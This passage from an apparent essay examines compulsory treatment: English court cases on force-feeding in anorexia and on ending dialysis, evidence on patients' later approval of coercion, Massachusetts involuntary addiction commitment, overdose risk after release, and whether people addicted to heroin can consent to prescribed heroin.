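In 2026 the Court of Appeal considered who should take disputes like this one to a judge. In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, Robert Barnor's family wanted the Court of Protection to review his hospital's decision to end his dialysis. Theis J refused them permission on 17 February because she saw nothing for the court to decide once the doctors were no longer offering dialysis. The Court of Appeal reversed her. As Solicitors Journal explains, it also held that the NHS body that commissions the patient's care must bring such a case and pay for it, rather than the family. Barnor died on the morning of 27 February, the day set for his hearing.

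Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* objects that the ruling is hard to reconcile with an earlier Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, people who lack capacity cannot use the best interests test to demand more than anyone else could. A patient with capacity cannot insist on dialysis that doctors think inappropriate, so it seems odd to require a hearing about dialysis for a patient without capacity. But a judge cannot order the dialysis in either case, so the hearing does not entitle the patient without capacity to extra treatment.

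Both sides relied on *Townsend* at Patricia's hearing in July 2026. Her barrister cited its statement that clinical decisions are not exempt from the best interests test, and Cygnet's cited the rule that a court cannot compel doctors to treat. Peel J agreed with Cygnet, mainly because of how Parliament had divided powers between the two Acts. As the law stands, a court can consider whether an unconscious man's dialysis should continue if his family asks, but it cannot consider whether force-feeding is in Patricia's best interests, even though she is awake and objecting.

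The UK Supreme Court gave permission to appeal in *Townsend (Appellant) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Respondent)* on 29 June 2026 and will hear the case on 12 and 13 January 2027. The hospital trust disputes the duty to apply to the court. Barnor's daughter argues that the Court of Appeal should have ordered treatment to continue until the hearing. Neither appeal is about patients detained under the Mental Health Act, so a win for the family would probably not let Patricia return to the Court of Protection.

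## What patients say after compulsory treatment for anorexia

Doctors who feed a patient by force often expect her to thank them later, and clinicians gave evidence about such patients in Patricia's case. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone named this justification for compulsory treatment the "thank you" theory in 1975. According to the theory, a doctor who overrules a patient's refusal is acting on the judgement she will reach once treatment has cleared her mind and she is better able to decide, rather than putting his own judgement above hers.

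A patient's later approval of compulsory treatment is usually called *retrospective endorsement*. If it were a reliable guide to her authentic wishes, nobody would have to work out which of her wishes were authentic while she was starving, because she would say so herself when she was well. Researchers can check whether patients come to approve, but it is harder to check whether they approve because they now see more clearly or for some other reason.

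### Changed minds without gratitude

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested the theory on general psychiatric patients at two American hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission and re-interviewed 267 some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed to be there changed their minds.

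Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, asked a similar question of 139 patients with eating disorders at Johns Hopkins. Parents had admitted the patients under 18. All the adults were legally voluntary patients, though Guarda and colleagues note that such patients usually agree to treatment only under heavy pressure from other people. On admission, 46 patients did not agree that they needed to be there, but two weeks later 20 of them did.

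In both studies, the patients who had felt most coerced were less likely to change their minds:

| Patients who first said they did not need hospital | Later said they did | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with eating disorders | 17 of 30 | Guarda and colleagues |
| Under-18s with eating disorders, who reported more coercion | 3 of 16 | Guarda and colleagues |
| General patients who did not feel coerced | 13 of 18 | Gardner and colleagues |
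| General patients who felt coerced | 20 of 45 | Gardner and colleagues |

Gardner and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the involuntary patients who had said they did not need hospital still thought so afterwards. These numbers are small, and teenagers differ from adults in other ways. But doctors need the "thank you" theory only to justify treating patients who resist, and the evidence for it is weakest for those patients.

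Neither study found much sign that patients were grateful. Their ratings of how much others had coerced them stayed the same, even though many now believed that they had needed treatment. Gardner and colleagues compared this to how people may feel that an ordeal made them stronger without being grateful to whoever put them through it. *Eating Disorders and Coercion*, an editorial welcoming the Johns Hopkins study, claimed that the perception of coercion "does not endure long", although the study had found no change in it.

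The Johns Hopkins figures may also overstate the support for the theory. Guarda and colleagues left out 74 patients who filled in only one questionnaire. These patients stayed 12.5 days on average, so many had probably gone before the second was due. The remaining patients answered while still in treatment, and Guarda and colleagues warn that some may have wanted to please the staff or get home sooner. A patient also counted as having changed her mind if she moved from the midpoint of a five-point scale to the next point up.

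Across general psychiatry, the results vary widely. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later thought that their involuntary admission was justified or their treatment beneficial. It also cites a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person.

### Compulsion from people they trusted

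Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, asked 29 patients aged 15 to 26 whether doctors should ever treat someone with anorexia who does not agree. All said yes if the patient's life was in danger. Many had resisted treatment themselves but were later grateful for it. One hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". Doctors had formally detained only two of the 29, but 15 described losing their freedom to choose, sometimes because staff had threatened to detain them.

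Most patients thought that compulsion would not lead to recovery when the patient's life was not at risk. One said that she was pushed to gain weight faster than she could bear, started vomiting after meals, and found it very hard to tell her psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who looked only at her weight might have thought that the pressure was working.

These patients cared less about how much freedom they had lost than about how parents and staff had treated them. Some who had no choice described this as care. Others felt staff had belittled or punished them, and resented it. One patient urged staff to listen to people who resist and "not to assume you know why they are resisting", advice that also applies to Patricia's objection to restraint.

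This complicates the "thank you" theory. Two equally ill patients might face the same restrictions, but only one might approve later, because her nurses had listened to her. Her approval would then be better evidence of how the nurses treated her than of whether anyone should have overruled her.

Patients who had experienced more compulsion gave less favourable accounts in interviews. Over half of the participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had been through formal compulsory treatment. They generally viewed inpatient care negatively, including voluntary care, although many acknowledged afterwards that they had needed it, particularly to improve their nutrition. The 30 adults interviewed for *Involuntary treatment* (2023), who had all been treated involuntarily for anorexia, had mixed views.

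### Weight gain and deaths

Patients' opinions matter less if it is clear whether compulsory treatment saves lives. *Compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Ramsay, Ward and colleagues, 1999) compared 81 compulsory patients with 81 voluntary patients from the Maudsley Hospital in London. The compulsory patients gained as much weight in hospital but took longer. An average of 5.7 years after admission, 10 of 79 compulsory patients had died, compared with 2 of 78 voluntary patients.

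Doctors compel the patients they are most worried about, so the higher death rate among compulsory patients does not show that compulsion killed them. These patients had more previous admissions and were more likely to have harmed themselves or suffered abuse as children. Suppose that 20 of every 100 such patients would die without treatment, and that compulsory treatment cuts this to 10. If 3 of every 100 voluntary patients die, the compulsory group will still have more than three times the death rate, even though compulsion saved ten lives per 100 patients. Ramsay and colleagues attributed the difference to this kind of selection, which is plausible, but their comparison could not prove it.

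The gap in death rates between compulsory and voluntary patients narrowed with time. In *Follow-up mortality study of compulsorily treated patients with anorexia nervosa*, Ward and colleagues (2015) traced the same patients about twenty years after admission. By then 27 had died, and the two groups' death rates no longer differed significantly. In an American cohort treated between 2012 and 2020, the death rate was lower among involuntary patients. *Causes of death in patients with a history of severe anorexia nervosa* (2024) reports that 10 of 141 involuntary patients (7 per cent) and 25 of 229 voluntary patients (11 per cent) had died. These rates are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

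Other comparisons of involuntary and voluntary patients mostly find little difference in outcomes. *Involuntary Treatment for Child and Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* describes a meta-analysis of three follow-up studies that found no difference in mortality, and a small study that found similar weight, readmissions and quality of life about four years after discharge. Involuntary patients stayed in hospital longer, and staff fed more of them by tube. *Compulsory treatment for anorexia nervosa in Israel* (2015) found that compulsory treatment might be as beneficial as voluntary treatment, and recommended using it earlier and more often.

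That recommendation goes beyond the evidence. Nearly all of these studies compare patients who were forced into treatment with patients who accepted it. A doctor whose patient refuses treatment needs to know how that patient would do if left alone, or if the doctor kept offering help she could turn down. Researchers could hardly run a randomized trial to find out, because it would mean leaving some starving patients untreated.

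Recent reviews have not filled this gap. *Clinical, legal and ethical implications of coercion* includes 34 of the 9,911 articles found in a search of the literature from 2013 to 2023, and these include commentaries and case reports as well as cohort studies. *Why them* (2024), a systematic review of young people who receive compulsory treatment, suggests that long and inconsistent treatment may isolate patients and lead them to identify more with their anorexia. They may then resist treatment more, which makes compulsion more likely. If so, earlier care partly causes some of the refusals that doctors override.

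### Harm from feeding under restraint

Much of the evidence of trauma comes from patients' own accounts. Both E and FF linked force-feeding to sexual violence they had suffered. Such histories may not be unusual among force-fed patients, since Ramsay and colleagues found that childhood abuse made compulsory admission more likely. Staff may therefore be restraining the patients who find it most frightening.

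The College of Intensive Care Medicine's guidance, *Referring patients with severe eating disorders to critical care* (2026), warns that tube feeding under any form of restraint is likely to cause distress and may have a significant psychological impact on the patient and those close to her. Restraint can break a severely underweight patient's bones, and she may injure her nose if she tries to pull out a tube that staff have fixed in place. Deep sedation avoids a struggle, but it usually requires a ventilator and can lead to pneumonia and lung injury. Intensive care staff have also reported moral distress at restraining patients who seem able to decide for themselves.

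A patient can be traumatised and still think her doctors were right, but trauma can also keep her away from help. One of the 29 patients Tan and colleagues interviewed had declined treatment because of a bad experience in hospital.

### What later approval can prove

Studies of later approval leave out the people most likely to disapprove. Gardner and colleagues could not reinterview 38 per cent of their patients, although those patients had been no more likely than the others to object at admission. Patients who avoid services are hard to find through clinics, which is a reason to recruit elsewhere. Fuller, Tan and Nicholls (2023) recruited through the eating disorder charity Beat for *Nasogastric tube feeding under restraint*. No method can reach patients who died, whether after compulsory treatment or because nobody intervened, and some in the second group might have wished that someone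 had intervened.

Treatment can also cause patients to approve of it. A boy whose parents send him to a strict boarding school at eleven, against his will, may grow up to approve of the school because it taught him what to admire. His approval shows that the school shaped him, but his objection at the time may still have been reasonable. Anorexia differs in an important way because starvation impairs thought, and food can reverse this without anyone persuading the patient of anything. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* says that patients' attitudes could change during admission because their decision-making capacity has improved, which a study found in a third of patients, or because they have given up resisting. Patients would give the same answers on a questionnaire in either case.

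If doctors predict that patients will approve of their treatment once they recover, and then treat disapproval as a sign that a patient has not recovered, no answer a patient gives can count against the treatment. *Relapse in Eating Disorders* lists a British study of 12 women who had been detained for anorexia, 11 of whom still had symptoms, so discounting the views of patients who were still ill would leave only one woman's opinion.

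Recovery seems to affect how far patients accept treatment, according to *Living and leaving a life of coercion* (Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2023), cited in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*. This may be because recovered patients see more clearly, but patients would also naturally think better of a treatment that helped them, and someone who went through months of forced feeding without benefit has a good reason to object. Objecting doesn't always go with worse illness either. In the study by Gardner and colleagues, which was in general psychiatry and may not hold for anorexia, patients who said they did not need hospital had milder symptoms on average than those who said they did.

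The best evidence for the theory would come from a woman who, five years after discharge, has kept her weight up and no longer depends on the people who fed her. She would tell a researcher with no connection to them that they were right, as she had said every time since she left. Starvation would not be distorting her answer, and she would have had years to reject what the clinic taught her. Her answer would be even more convincing if she also called the restraint cruel, because that would show she felt free to criticise. Many of the patients in the study by Gardner and colleagues gave mixed answers of this kind after they had gone home.

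Even then, her later approval does not mean she consented to the original treatment. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this may show that doctors were right not to put too much weight on the refusals. That supports treating similar patients, but it gives less guidance about someone like Patricia, who still opposed force-feeding after going through it repeatedly. If a patient approves treatment in advance, while she is well, her approval at least cannot be a result of that treatment.

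### Safeguards since August 2026

The College of Intensive Care Medicine, formerly a Faculty, published its framework in August 2026. The Faculty developed it with the Royal College of Psychiatrists, according to the Intensive Care Society's *Referring patients with severe eating disorders to critical care* (2026), which endorses the framework. The framework covers adults across the UK with life-threatening complications of an eating disorder for whom other treatments have failed. It guides clinicians and does not change the law.

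The College of Intensive Care Medicine says that doctors should rarely sedate a patient intravenously to feed her, and then only as a last resort to save her life, never because a specialist bed is unavailable. Except in an emergency, a consultant psychiatrist must first assess her capacity in person. Doctors considering a ventilator must get a second opinion from a specialist in eating disorders. Doctors must also set goals for weight and for the length of sedation at the outset, and consider alternatives if they cannot meet them. Hospitals must not use security guards to hold patients down. These rules may prevent some sedation, since the college's editorial group had seen cases in which doctors had not fully explored safer options and later managed to avoid ventilation.

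The framework also requires staff to involve patients in decisions even when they are detained or lack capacity. Staff should offer them a chance to talk before, during and after any restraint. Patients fed under restraint in intensive care should have access to help for post-traumatic symptoms. LV might have benefited from this, because a judge authorised her sedation before anyone representing her had managed to speak to her.

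Other passages in the framework give a refusal less weight. They say that a patient who refuses food is not really choosing to turn down treatment, because the refusal is a symptom of her illness. A psychiatrist who starts from that description may have decided what the refusal means before meeting the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's rule that care plans must not state opinions about a patient's capacity in advance.

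It also advises doctors not to base these decisions mainly on whether treatment seems futile, because most patients who deteriorate acutely will improve after treatment for that episode. The editorial group included Paul Robinson, who had argued for feeding Patricia in 2023. English judges have often relied on futility when they declined to order forced treatment, but they were usually asking whether any improvement would last. LV's improvement under sedation, for example, did not last. The College acknowledges that there is little published data on what happens to such patients, and calls for a more formal reporting system.

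## Compulsory addiction treatment in Massachusetts and beyond

In Massachusetts, a mother who fears that heroin will kill her adult son can ask a judge to have him locked up for treatment, even if he has committed no crime and does not want to go. Lawyers call this *involuntary commitment*. The legislature passed the present law, Section 35, in 1970, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Should Massachusetts Put Women with a Substance Abuse Problem in Prison*. Courts commit more than 6,000 people a year under it, according to Harvard Public Health.

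Under *Mass. General Laws c.123 § 35*, a police officer, doctor, spouse, blood relative, guardian or court official may file the petition. If the judge thinks the son won't come to court, police can arrest him on a warrant. A clinician must examine him before the hearing. He has a right to a lawyer and may call his own expert. The Section 35 Commission (2019), a panel the legislature set up to study the law, noted that he may be handcuffed or shackled throughout. Afterwards he waits in a holding cell, sometimes for hours, until sheriff's deputies drive him to the facility in restraints.

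The judge must find clear and convincing evidence that he has an alcohol or drug use disorder, and that it is likely to result in serious harm to him or someone else. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Health and Human Services' *Report on the Plan to End Operations* explains that the harm must be likely within days or weeks, not months, and that the judge must consider less restrictive alternatives. The commitment can last up to 90 days. Staff must review it on days 30, 45, 60 and 75, and can release him early if they decide in writing that he is no longer likely to suffer or cause serious harm.

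How often people use the law depends partly on how easy it is to use. In 2017, a Boston court began letting healthcare providers fax in their paperwork instead of appearing in person. *Use of Involuntary Emergency Treatment by Physicians and Law Enforcement* reports that petitions in that court rose from 112 in 2016 to 417 in 2018, while petitions elsewhere in the city rose by 30 per cent. Doctors and police filed 11 of the petitions in 2016 and 274 in 2018, a roughly 25-fold increase that greater need among their patients could hardly explain on its own.

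### Has the drug taken over the person's will?

Supporters of commitment say that the drug has taken over the person's will and that treatment gives it back. Kentucky named its commitment law after Casey Wethington, whose mother campaigns for such laws. According to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Involuntary Commitment for Substance Use Disorder Act* (2026), she argues that the law lets families act for an adult whose impairment keeps him from recognising that he needs treatment. On this view, the judge respects the person's own values, because he would want to be free of heroin if he could think clearly and may recently have said so.

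This justifies committing him only if he really wants to stop, the drug is what prevents him, and a period in a locked facility would leave him better able to do what he wants. Section 35 does not require a judge to find any of this. Its definition of a drug use disorder covers a person who "has lost the power of self-control", but it also covers one whose drug use substantially injures his health or disrupts his life. A man who decided years ago that heroin was worth the risk can therefore meet the definition as easily as one who keeps trying to quit. Philosophers also dispute how far craving takes away the ability to decide, which matters for consent to treatment as well as for refusal.

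The judge must always find a likelihood of serious harm. The Constitution partly requires this, because the US Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state may not confine someone who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom. So the law, like the English Mental Health Act, relies on disorder and danger rather than on the argument about the will, which explains why commitment might be good for some people.

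Some people seem to fit the supporters' description well. The 2019 commission voted nine to one, with 12 abstentions, that nobody should use Section 35 for "voluntary commitments", so some people had evidently been asking judges to commit them. They may have known that they would walk out of an ordinary clinic on the second day, but they may also have found that a court order was the quickest way to get a bed. Patty Vehmeyer, who had her 28-year-old son committed, told Prison Legal News that it was "the only way I could get him in somewhere" for more than two or three days. If longer voluntary treatment wasn't available to him, we can infer little about his will from his failure to take it.

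### Prison beds for men who had committed no crime

For years, Massachusetts held some of the people it committed for addiction treatment in prisons. It eventually stopped holding women at its Framingham prison if they were detained only for addiction. According to the *Doe v. Mici amended complaint* (2020), the state's health secretary welcomed the change by saying that drug misuse "is not a crime" but an illness. The change did not apply to men, and WBUR (2020) reports that the state began sending them to a prison in Plymouth in 2017. More than 2,000 men a year were committed to prisons, according to the complaint.

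Prisoners' Legal Services of Massachusetts filed that case as a class action in March 2019 on behalf of men at the Plymouth unit, the Massachusetts Alcohol and Substance Abuse Center. The suit described filthy conditions and degrading treatment, according to CommonWealth Beacon. One man, Sean, told Prison Legal News that he had run away because he could not bear methadone withdrawal without medication, which the unit had no licence to provide. The statute now requires every facility that takes people committed for drug use to offer approved opioid medications to anyone for whom they are medically appropriate.

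Some families spoke well of these places. Vehmeyer credited the Plymouth unit with saving her son's life. Another father, Derick, told New England Public Media (2022) that his son had been through well over a dozen rehabilitation centres and thought the sheriff's unit at the jail in Ludlow was one of the better ones. The son had also been held at Plymouth, and called the difference between the two "radical". Patients with anorexia similarly told Tan and her colleagues that how staff treated them mattered more than how much freedom they had lost. A bad result at Plymouth could therefore be due to the prison rather than the compulsion.

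The 2019 commission voted 13 to one to end the use of criminal justice facilities for these men, provided that the state paid for replacement beds. Eight members abstained, including all the state employees on the commission, who did so because of the lawsuit. In 2024 the legislature ordered officials to plan for the Plymouth unit to stop taking committed patients by 31 December 2026, but allowed courts to keep sending men there until there were enough beds elsewhere.

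That exception may matter a great deal. The Executive Office of Health and Human Services estimated in its 2026 report that the state would need 18 to 41 more beds, and said that no facility had added any between November 2025 and April 2026. Judges still made 519 commitments to Plymouth in the 2025 financial year. Of 45 referrals over nine weeks, 21 involved men who also had criminal charges pending. Others went there because they had complex medical needs or a history of violence, or because no other bed was free. Officials found, however, that a state mental health unit in Taunton could safely manage most of the violent or disruptive patients. Even after Plymouth closes, judges will be able to send men to the sheriff's unit, which has 144 beds.

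### Commitment, drug courts and family pressure

People often use "forced treatment" to mean three different things, which Collins (2025) distinguishes in *Narrative Review of the Literature on Involuntary Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, a position paper that opposes routine commitment. Under commitment, a locked facility holds the person whether or not he agrees. A drug court offers treatment to someone facing a criminal charge as a way to avoid a penalty such as jail, so he can refuse if he accepts the penalty. Family pressure is less formal. For example, a wife may say she will leave unless her husband gets help, but he can still refuse.

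Results from one kind of pressure may not apply to another. A man who picks treatment over jail has at least made a choice, and he may work harder at treatment for that reason. A man in a drug court may also have a wife who is threatening to leave. Klag and colleagues pointed out in a 2005 review, which Collins cites, that overlapping pressures make it hard to tell which one affected the outcome. Collins also complains that a 2023 review by Bahji and colleagues counted some court-mandated treatment as involuntary.

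Researchers can sometimes assign defendants to drug courts at random, but *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* (Campbell, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether treatment orders improve health. The review found 11 studies with 4,643 participants, including seven randomised trials. None reported on quality of life or general functioning, the outcomes the reviewers most wanted to know about. The comparison of positive drug tests included only ten people. Among 1,533 people, depression was slightly less common under treatment orders, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

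In a companion review, France and colleagues (2025) examined 25 studies of how participants and staff experienced such orders, mostly in American drug courts. People under orders often thought that treatment had reduced or stopped their drug use, lowered their risk of dying and improved their sense of who they were. They also said that it added to their stress and made old traumas worse, and that coercion hindered real change. None of the studies interviewed relatives, who in Massachusetts may start the process. These accounts of how treatment seemed to people cannot show whether they would have done as well without an order.

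### Overdose after release

The most serious worry about commitment is that it may kill people. Someone who takes heroin every day develops *tolerance*, meaning his body adapts and he needs more of the drug for the same effect. After some weeks without heroin, he loses much of his tolerance, and if he returns to his old dose when he gets out, it may stop his breathing. Fentanyl makes it easier to misjudge a dose, because it is much stronger than heroin and varies in strength from batch to batch. Methadone or buprenorphine can maintain his tolerance and reduce his craving, so a facility that withholds them increases the danger.

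Massachusetts links state records about the same person. Collins reports that a state analysis published in 2019 found a higher risk of fatal overdose among people with a history of involuntary treatment than among people without one. Messinger and Beletsky (2025), in *What's Old Is New Again in Addiction Treatment*, cite the state's data as a reason to prefer voluntary care. But families and doctors petition for the people they think are closest to death, so this comparison has the same selection problem as the Maudsley study of anorexia patients. The state also found that non-fatal overdoses were more likely in the 30 to 90 days after involuntary treatment than after equivalent voluntary treatment. Selection is a less ready explanation for that difference, though severity could still account for some of it.

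Under Sweden's national law on compulsory addiction care, a court can order up to six months of care if local social services apply for it. The grounds include serious danger to the person's health and an obvious risk that he will ruin his life. The second ground is much broader than anything in Section 35, and an American court might well find it unconstitutional. It also comes closer to a judgement about what makes a life go well, since a person can ruin his life by other people's standards without being in any physical danger.

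Ledberg and Reitan used Swedish national records to compare the risk of death in the first two weeks after release from compulsory care with the risk in later periods. Collins reports that the risk was 2.6 to 3.7 times as high in the first two weeks, and that overdoses and other external causes accounted for the excess. Because the study compares the same group of people at different times, the peak cannot be explained by the greater severity of their addiction, but it can be explained by loss of tolerance. People who leave voluntary detoxification after weeks without opioids also lose tolerance, so the danger comes from abstinence without adequate follow-up, whether or not the abstinence was compulsory.

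The Swedish peak leaves out the deaths that confinement prevents, so it does not show that compulsory care causes more deaths than it prevents. By a rough calculation, two weeks at 3.7 times the usual risk add as much danger as about five and a half weeks of ordinary risk, and two weeks at 2.6 times the usual risk add about three weeks' worth. Suppose that nobody dies in the facility and that a man would otherwise have faced ordinary risk outside. Holding him for three months would then spare him more danger than his release adds, while holding him for two weeks would spare him less. A man whose family has just gone to court may be at more than ordinary risk, which would favour holding him. But if he is no safer in the long run, much of the benefit will come from delaying the danger.

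Other evidence points weakly against commitment. A second Swedish study, by Scarpa and colleagues, found more deaths related to drugs or alcohol among people who had been through compulsory care than among matched people who had not. Researchers can use records to match people by age or diagnosis, but the records rarely describe the crisis that led someone to apply for compulsion. In the United States, Cochran and colleagues found that opioid deaths rose faster in 2020 and 2021 in states with commitment laws than in states without them. Collins treats this as part of the same pattern, but the evidence is weak because she also says that many of these laws are not in active use, and an unused law cannot cause deaths. Fentanyl may also have reached some of those states at a different time or in larger amounts.

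### Do people drink or use less afterwards?

The most favourable study comes from New South Wales, Australia, where doctors can hold people with severe addiction in a locked hospital ward for up to 28 days, followed by up to six months of voluntary aftercare. Vuong and colleagues (2022) compared 231 people treated there for alcohol problems against their will with 231 people who had accepted treatment. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Civil commitment to treatment associated with reduced healthcare utilization*, the involuntary patients visited emergency departments 44 per cent less in the year after treatment than in the year before, and their unplanned hospital admissions fell by 51 per cent. The voluntary patients' figures fell by a similar amount.

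This is encouraging, but the fall could have happened without the treatment. Doctors usually commit people during an unusually bad period, and a person who went to hospital eight times in one year will probably go less often in the next. The same is true of the voluntary patients, whom the researchers chose because they had been to hospital about as often. The researchers had no measure of how severe the addiction was, and left out about 100 involuntary patients because of missing data. They also measured hospital use but not drinking. We can learn little about heroin from the results, because the risk of a fatal dose after a few weeks' abstinence is far higher with heroin than with alcohol.

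Norwegian law also allows compulsory treatment when someone is risking their life through drug use and will not accept help. In *Improved drug-use patterns at 6 months post-discharge*, Pasareanu, Vederhus and colleagues (2016) followed 65 compulsory and 137 voluntary patients and found that drug-use patterns had improved six months after discharge. *Mental distress following inpatient substance use treatment, modified by substance use* reported that both groups felt better during treatment, but six months later the compulsory patients were as distressed as before it, while the voluntary patients had kept their gains. Only current drug use predicted worse distress.

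American studies are smaller or leave out the most important information. For *Outcomes for Patients Discharged to Involuntary Commitment for Substance Use Disorder* (2023), Messinger and colleagues reviewed the records of 22 patients whom a hospital had sent directly to commitment, including a year of later healthcare use. Alcohol was the main problem for 91 per cent of them, so this study also provides little evidence about opioids. Collins describes another small American group in which a third of the patients relapsed on the day they got out, and the average time to relapse was about 72 days. Those who relapsed at once had been through withdrawal and were no longer intoxicated. Either treatment had not restored their control over their drug use, or they had not wanted to stop. Both possibilities weaken the argument about the will, at least in their case.

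In Washington State, people committed under Ricky's Law used emergency departments less over the next six months and were less often homeless. But they were less likely to attend follow-up treatment, and the number of arrests did not change. The state has not published figures on overdoses or deaths.

Two systematic reviews cover the research from the rest of the world. Werb and colleagues (2016) found nine suitable studies of compulsory treatment, five of which Collins counts as truly involuntary. None of the five found a lasting improvement in drug use, and in some Chinese groups more than 90 per cent of people relapsed. Bahji and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies of coerced treatment, including eight of involuntary treatment, and found no programme that clearly reduced drug use. When coerced treatment had good results, it was mostly in keeping people in the programme, as would be expected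 if they faced a penalty for leaving.

Collins concludes that involuntary treatment does not meet basic standards of evidence and should remain a last resort. That seems right as a claim about what researchers have established. They have not shown that commitment is useless, because none of the involuntary programmes in these reviews was American and some were very unlike a hospital. A man who relapses after a year in a Chinese detention centre, for example, has not had the treatment that a good ward in Boston could give him. However, Collins points out that American facilities rarely offer the best treatments either.

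### Drug detention centres

The compulsory drug detention centres of East and Southeast Asia are among the worst places that governments have run in the name of treatment. Police or local officials could send people there for months or years, often without a trial. In March 2012, twelve United Nations agencies called on governments to close the centres and offer voluntary services instead, citing reports of forced labour, physical and sexual violence, and denial of health care.

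Malaysia turned some of its centres into voluntary clinics, but other governments kept theirs, and in 2020 UN agencies again called for them to close. According to Collins, the World Health Organization has also called for such facilities to close because they do not work, abuse detainees, lack effective medication and spread disease.

The Massachusetts system is very different because it has judges, lawyers and a 90-day limit on commitment. But something similar happened there on a smaller scale when the state needed locked beds and used a prison because it had one. Anyone who justifies confinement as treatment should at least have to show that the people confined receive treatment.

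### New laws and a model act

The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, which drafts model laws for American states, counted 34 states in December 2024 where a judge could commit someone mainly for a drug use disorder. Its model act of May 2026 uses the same count, which comes from its survey *Involuntary Commitment of Those with Substance Use Disorder* (2024). Rhode Island allows commitment for alcohol only, and the other 15 states also require a mental illness. The Recovery Research Institute counts 36 states and Harvard Public Health counts 38, probably because they treat borderline laws differently. None of these totals measures how often judges use the laws.

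Governments are now encouraging wider use of compulsory treatment. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to promote civil commitment, especially for people living on the streets who could not look after themselves. The order could not change state commitment laws, but federal grants can influence what states do. The Canadian province of Alberta passed its Compassionate Intervention Act the same year. It allows relatives, health professionals and police to apply to a commission, which may order up to three months of treatment in a secure facility or up to six months in the community.

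The American model act is more cautious than either, although the White House's drug policy office paid for it. It would allow commitment only for severe disorders (at least six of the eleven standard symptoms) and only when recent acts show a grave risk of imminent physical harm. It also provides for an independent review board, public reporting of results, and plans to prevent overdose after release. Even so, many members of its working group asked to stay anonymous, and some thought any such law should restrict commitment rather than extend it.

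The reporting requirement may be the most useful part. Many states collect no data on commitment, so they could expand its use for years without learning whether more people survived.

### People who would die before they asked for help

The best reply to these doubts is that some people will die before they ask for help. An addicted man may refuse treatment every day until he dies of an overdose, however much voluntary treatment is available. In a survey of 165 American addiction doctors, which the model act's drafters cite, 61 per cent favoured commitment, 22 per cent opposed it and the rest were unsure. Supporters can also say that the lack of good trials counts equally against both sides, since nobody has shown whether commitment saves more lives than leaving such people alone.

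This reply is strong when someone is in immediate danger and has refused treatment that was actually available to him. As in Patricia's case, it does not depend on knowing which of his wishes is authentic. It is much weaker when he has spent months on a waiting list, or when he would only go through withdrawal in a locked unit and then be released. Supporters also cannot rely on any thanks he offers later, which was doubtful evidence even for anorexia patients.

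When evidence is missing, supporters of compulsory treatment also have somewhat more to prove, because it is reasonable to expect a doctor who wants to lock up a patient for the patient's own good to show that it does some good. Six members of the 2019 commission voted to begin reducing or ending the use of Section 35 for roughly this reason, with three against and 13 abstaining. All 18 members who voted on the question wanted the state to study the law's results properly and to expand treatment that people can get on the day they ask for it.

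Researchers could study compulsory treatment without turning anyone away at random, by comparing people whom a judge committed with people whom the judge did not. In 2018, doctors and police filed 274 petitions in the Boston court that accepted faxes, and 170 led to commitment. Researchers could follow both groups, focusing on cases that another judge might have decided differently. The groups would still differ somewhat, but a doctor or police officer had thought each person was in enough danger to take to court. That makes the people who were not committed a much better comparison than patients who walked into a clinic by themselves.

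## Prescribed heroin and supervised use: serving the goals people have now

*Harm reduction* means services that make drug use less dangerous without requiring anyone to stop. A nurse may hand out clean needles, or watch for overdoses while people inject drugs they bought on the street. In a few countries, a doctor may prescribe heroin itself. These services start from what people want now, whereas supporters of commitment appeal to a wish to be free of the drug. But a doctor needs a patient's consent to prescribe heroin, and if addiction leaves the patient unable to refuse the drug, that consent may mean very little.

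The philosopher Louis Charland raised this problem in *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), when researchers were planning a study that would offer free heroin to addicted people in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver. The Globe and Mail's *Heroin Study Violates Ethics, Academic Says* (2002) reports that he asked how anyone addicted to heroin could voluntarily consent to the study. He had put the question to Cynthia, a recovering heroin addict at a local clinic. Charland argued that addicted people could not say no to the offer.

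### Can someone addicted to heroin agree to be given it?

To consent, a person must be able to weigh risks and benefits, which takes a reasonably stable set of values. Charland argued that severe addiction undermines both. Addiction is compulsive by definition, so we should doubt that someone offered the very drug she craves can weigh the offer, and the drug may have displaced the values she would need to do so. He concluded that researchers should presume people with severe addiction incompetent until someone shows otherwise. In *Decisional Capacity and Responsibility in Addiction* (2011), he added that they overvalue the drug throughout active addiction, not only when intoxicated or in withdrawal.

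This is very close to the argument from pathological values in anorexia. English judges often accept that argument for anorexia, but have treated alcohol differently. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, found only one reported case in which a court considered whether alcohol dependence took away capacity. That was X's case, and the judge accepted that she could decide about drinking but not about food. They point out that the Mental Capacity Act's test can give either answer for either condition, and they suspect that judges' values influence which answer they choose. If so, applying the test more carefully would not settle whether Cynthia could consent.

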